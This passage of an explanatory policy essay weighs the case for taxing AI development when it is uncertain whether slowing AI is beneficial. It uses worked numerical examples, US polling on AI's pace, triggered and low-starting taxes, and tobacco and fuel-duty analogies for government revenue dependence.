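However, the tax might delay finding out whether slowing is good. felipecalerof warns that pausing too early would stop people from learning where the critical window is. If the figures in the example are yearly, a year's delay in finding out costs £450, so a one-year tax that gains £50 isn't worth having if it causes a delay of more than about six weeks. This matters less if people learn mainly by studying existing systems, because a tax on developing new ones need not prevent that.

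### Irreversible losses on both sides

Suppose the government will learn in a year whether slowing is good, and can then withdraw whatever this year's research produced. If withdrawal undoes half the harm, a harmful unit does £20 of damage. A beneficial unit does £20 of good, so the two cases cancel out and the best tax this year is zero. If withdrawal is impossible, the best tax is £10. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to tax before the answer is known.

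People who want faster AI can make the same argument about delay. If labs could catch up after a mistaken slowdown and recover half of the lost benefit, giving up a beneficial unit would cost outsiders only £10. The best tax would then be £15 if the harm were irreversible. But a patient who dies during the delay gets nothing from a cure that arrives later. The table gives the best tax this year in each case, holding the labs' own losses fixed.

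| | Labs can recover half of the lost benefit | Labs can recover none of it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal undoes half of the harm | £5 | £0 |
| Withdrawal undoes none of it | £15 | £10 |

Whether irreversibility favours slowing AI therefore depends on how much each mistake would permanently destroy. Extinction would kill everyone and leave nobody to correct the mistake, whereas a government that slowed AI for a year and then found it safe could stop slowing it. Delay also causes permanent losses, because people die whom earlier AI would have saved, and these deaths increase with the length of the delay. The difference between the two mistakes is therefore smaller if the slowdown lasts for decades. It is also smaller if the slowdown gives a rival country a permanent lead.

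### Facts and values

Two officials might disagree about *e* because they disagree about facts, such as whether a catastrophe is likely. Or they might agree on every probability but disagree about values, such as how much future generations matter.

Averaging is a reasonable response to the first kind. If two equally good forecasters put the danger at 1% and 9%, guessing 5% is safer than picking one of their estimates at random, and evidence may later show who was closer.

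Now suppose the officials agree about the facts. One, who counts only people alive today and hopes for medical advances, puts *e* at −£20. The other, who also counts future generations, puts it at £40. A £10 tax could still be a compromise, but it isn't a best guess, because no test could show which official was right. The £450 benefit from finding out also disappears.

The average also depends on how the officials turn their values into pounds. If the second official decided that losing all future generations was a hundred times worse, *e* would be £4,000 and the average £1,990. The view with the biggest numbers would then almost entirely determine the tax. Philosophers have not agreed on how to put such views on a common scale.

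Adding up what people would pay uses a common scale, but it gives rich people's values more weight. Voting counts everyone equally but ignores how much they care. Suppose five voters' preferred taxes are −£20, £0, £10, £20 and £400, and each votes for whichever option is closest to their own. A £10 tax would beat any other rate in a head-to-head vote, although the average preferred tax is £82.

People also differ in how willing they are to take risks. Without a tax, the research in the first example is worth £7,000 to society if it is beneficial and £1,000 if it is harmful. A £40 tax would change those figures to £5,400 and £1,800, leaving society £400 worse off on average but improving the worst outcome by £800. People could reasonably disagree about whether to accept that trade, depending on how cautious they are. Caution does not always favour slowing, because someone whose greatest fear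 is a rival's permanent lead might want insurance against that instead.

### Can public opinion decide?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 adults in which 64% said so, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% said it was developing too slowly. YouGov (2026) found that majorities in both parties and all age groups thought AI was advancing too quickly.

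It is less clear what people mean when they say AI development is moving too quickly. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 6 in 10 registered voters thought the *use* of AI was moving too quickly, nearly the same share as for development. Many people may be expressing general unease about AI, in which case the polls don't help decide whether to tax research or deployment.

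The polls may also make the public look more decided than it is. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 16% were "not sure" and 19% thought the pace was about right. In the AP-NORC poll, 27% said "about right" and only about 1% gave none of the three main answers (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Almost the same share said "too fast" in both polls, so unsure people may tend to choose "about right" if they have to pick. This is only a guess, because the polls were seven months apart.

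Majority support for slowing AI doesn't show that slowing passes the usual test for a public good, which adds up how much people would pay for it. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 64 would each pay £10 for a slower pace and 8 would each pay £100 to avoid it. The totals are £640 in favour and £800 against. AP-NORC reports no questions about taxes or about what people would give up for a slower pace, such as earlier medical treatments.

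Public opinion is better evidence about values than about facts. A majority's beliefs don't change the chance of a catastrophe, but voters have as much right as experts to decide how to weigh today's patients against future generations. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 American adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half say the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. This suggests that Americans have fairly cautious values. People in countries with worse hospitals might answer differently, and they would live with the same pace of AI development.

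People can also want slower AI without trusting politicians to slow it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and in the Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it.

### Taxes that leave the pace alone

A government that is unsure whether slowing AI is good could still raise money in ways that barely affect the pace of development, and it may need the money anyway. Gordon and Patel cite estimates in which AI lowers America's projected federal debt in 2056 from 175% of GDP to 126% at best, still well above today's 101%.

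One option is a tax on consumption. Korinek and Lockwood explain that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a tax on existing wealth. It gives people no reason to invest less, because they owe the same rate whenever they spend. Muresianu, of the Tax Foundation, opposes special taxes on AI but thinks a shift towards taxing consumption is justified whatever AI's effects turn out to be.

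Another option is a tax on profits above the normal return. Suppose a 20% tax lets a lab deduct the full cost of its chips at once. The lab spends £100 million on chips and saves £20 million in tax, so it puts in only £80 million of its own money. If the chips bring in £107 million the next year, it keeps £85.6 million after tax. That is a 7% return on its £80 million, the same as without the tax. If the chips bring in £150 million, the lab earns 50% with or without the tax. The tax therefore doesn't change which investments are worth making.

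This works only if the government also shares losses, which Korinek and Lockwood say is hard in practice. They add that a high return may be a reward for a risk that happened to pay off.

Leaving the pace alone means accepting whatever pace the labs choose, so it isn't neutral between beliefs about AI. If *e* averages £10, leaving the pace alone gives up an expected gain of only £50. If *e* averages £40, the expected loss is £800, however unsure people are about the exact figure. These taxes are therefore a good compromise only for people whose average for *e* is close to zero, though anyone can combine them with a separate policy on pace.

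### Taxes that wait for a warning

People who disagree about the future may still agree on what to do if a particular thing happens. Alex Bores, a New York politician who was running for Congress, proposed payments to Americans that would begin only if AI displaced many workers. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) quotes his team calling the plan "an insurance policy". A token tax would partly fund it. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* lists possible triggers, including a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, and a rapid rise in productivity without new jobs.

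An optimist can accept a triggered tax because they expect it never to start. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, defends Rep. Greg Casar's bill on similar grounds in a statement published by his office. She says the tax will raise little money if predictions of mass job losses are wrong. But Casar's tax would start without a trigger, and only the later increases depend on unemployment. According to PRIA, the bill measures unemployment with U-4, which includes people who have given up looking for work. An ordinary recession would also raise U-4, so the tax could go up even when AI hadn't caused the rise in unemployment.

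For dangerous AI, felipecalerof suggests watching how much AI speeds up researchers, how much of their compute labs use for their own research, and how fast test scores rise. Officials may react too slowly, so one option is a circuit-breaker that automatically slows development when a measure passes a threshold.

A triggered tax can do much better than a constant one if the warning is reliable. In the example where *e* is £40 or −£20, a £28 tax that starts only after a worrying result from the 80%-accurate test gains £196 on average, while the constant £10 tax gains £50. If the test were right only 57% of the time, a triggered tax would do no better than the constant one.

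The calculation holds only if the warning arrives before the harm, which may not happen in a sudden loss of control. Labs that expected a trigger might also hurry to finish research before it took effect, or train models to do well on the tests it relies on. And a trigger does little to resolve disagreements about values, because people can agree that the danger is 1% and still disagree about whether that is high enough to start the tax.

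### A low tax that can rise

A government could instead start with a low tax and adjust it. In the same example, a £2 tax gains £78 if research is harmful and loses £42 if it is beneficial, so it does little good or harm by itself. Its main benefit would be that officials learn to measure research compute and see how strongly labs respond to its price. They could also learn to measure compute without a tax, by requiring labs to report their use. Neither kind of knowledge would show whether slowing is good.

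felipecalerof sees a political case for starting weak, because a mild restriction is easier to accept and officials can tighten or relax it later. The blogger also gives the opposite argument, that a government with this power might use it when another policy would be better.

A government that can raise a tax may also choose not to. British governments have frozen the main rate of petrol duty since 2011–12, and the current rate includes a temporary 5p cut, according to *Fuel duties* (2025) by the OBR, the country's budget watchdog. City AM's *Autumn Budget* puts the total cost of the freezes at £120 billion. An AI tax might be easier to raise, since companies would pay it directly and most voters want slower AI. The government could also make increases automatic. Casar points to an American telephone fee that changes every quarter so that it raises enough to subsidise phones for poor households.

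### Would a government come to depend on the money?

A government that depends on AI revenue might resist slowing AI later. Something like this happened with tobacco. In a 1998 settlement, cigarette companies agreed to pay American states every year. In 2003 an Illinois judge awarded smokers more than $10 billion from Philip Morris and ordered the company to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal. Philip Morris warned that it might then miss its payments to the states. Washington State's Attorney General and 36 other attorneys general asked the judge to set a bond that would protect those payments, and he lowered the bond to $6.8 billion.

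The states were protecting the company's ability to pay, which is different from encouraging people to smoke. The attorney general said smoking had fallen substantially since the settlement, and that more than half of that year's settlement money went to public health programmes. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, reported that 21 states had raised their tobacco taxes the year before.

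Owning the industry seems to give a government a worse conflict of interest than taxing it. *Trends in Disease Burden Attributable to Tobacco in China, 1990–2017* says higher taxes are difficult in China because the tobacco regulator and the state tobacco company are effectively the same organisation. The article cites studies suggesting that an extra yuan of tax on each packet would raise government revenue by 65 billion yuan, though the state company would lose money. Ethiopia's parliament took 11 years to pass an international tobacco treaty into law, and *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* counts the state's ownership of the only cigarette maker among the reasons for the delay.

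This is a bigger worry for public shareholdings in AI companies, which ITEP, an American tax think tank, lists as one of three broad ways Congress could respond to AI. A government that owned half of a lab's shares would lose money whenever slowing reduced the lab's profits, while one that only collected a tax might want a higher rate.

British fuel duty shows a milder effect. It raises about £24 billion a year. In 2022 the budget watchdog called the loss of motoring taxes the largest single long-term fiscal cost of successful decarbonisation (OBR's *What does faster take up of electric cars mean for tax receipts*). The government still encourages people to buy electric cars, but from April 2028 it will charge their drivers 3p a mile. UK government's *The introduction of Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)* says this is half the equivalent rate of fuel duty, so drivers keep some incentive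 to switch. The watchdog expected the charge to reduce electric car sales by 440,000 over about five years and other measures to add back 320,000. UK government's *Electric Vehicle Excise Duty (eVED)* (2026) puts the net loss at only 2% of expected sales.

These cases suggest that dependence on AI revenue would affect strong measures against AI more than mild ones. In the original example, revenue peaks at a tax of £50 a unit, so a treasury that wanted money would go up to that rate. If the harm were £80 a unit, the best tax would also be £80, but it would raise £900 less than the £50 tax. A strict cap with no charge would raise nothing. People who fear a catastrophe therefore have the most reason to worry about how the government spends AI revenue. Spending it on one-off purposes, such as repaying debt, would create less dependence than paying for permanent programmes. Casar's bill would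 put all the money into a fund for jobs, so a later slowdown could reduce the fund's income while many people still needed those jobs.

### Choosing a pace without saying so

A tax can also slow AI while politicians discuss only the revenue. Casar has been open about the slowing effect, saying that delaying layoffs would be good for workers. When his office announced the August bill, it put more emphasis on making AI companies pay for jobs, though it also said the tax would save some.

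A tax's design is often a better guide to its effects than the speeches about it. Korinek and Lockwood advise exempting businesses from a token tax meant only to raise revenue. In his May article, Casar proposed a higher rate for big corporations than for individual users. That makes sense if the aim is to slow the replacement of workers, but it is the opposite of how a pure revenue tax should be designed.

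A government can keep the two decisions separate. Osmonbekov reports that Amodei, who wants limits on the pace of development, has also suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, with the money "redistributed in some way". A government could publish the delay it expects from each tax next to the expected revenue. In the earlier example, a permanent 2% token tax delayed AI by about a week, which someone unsure about slowing could probably ignore. For a tax large enough to delay AI by a year, the government would need to argue publicly that the delay is worth having.
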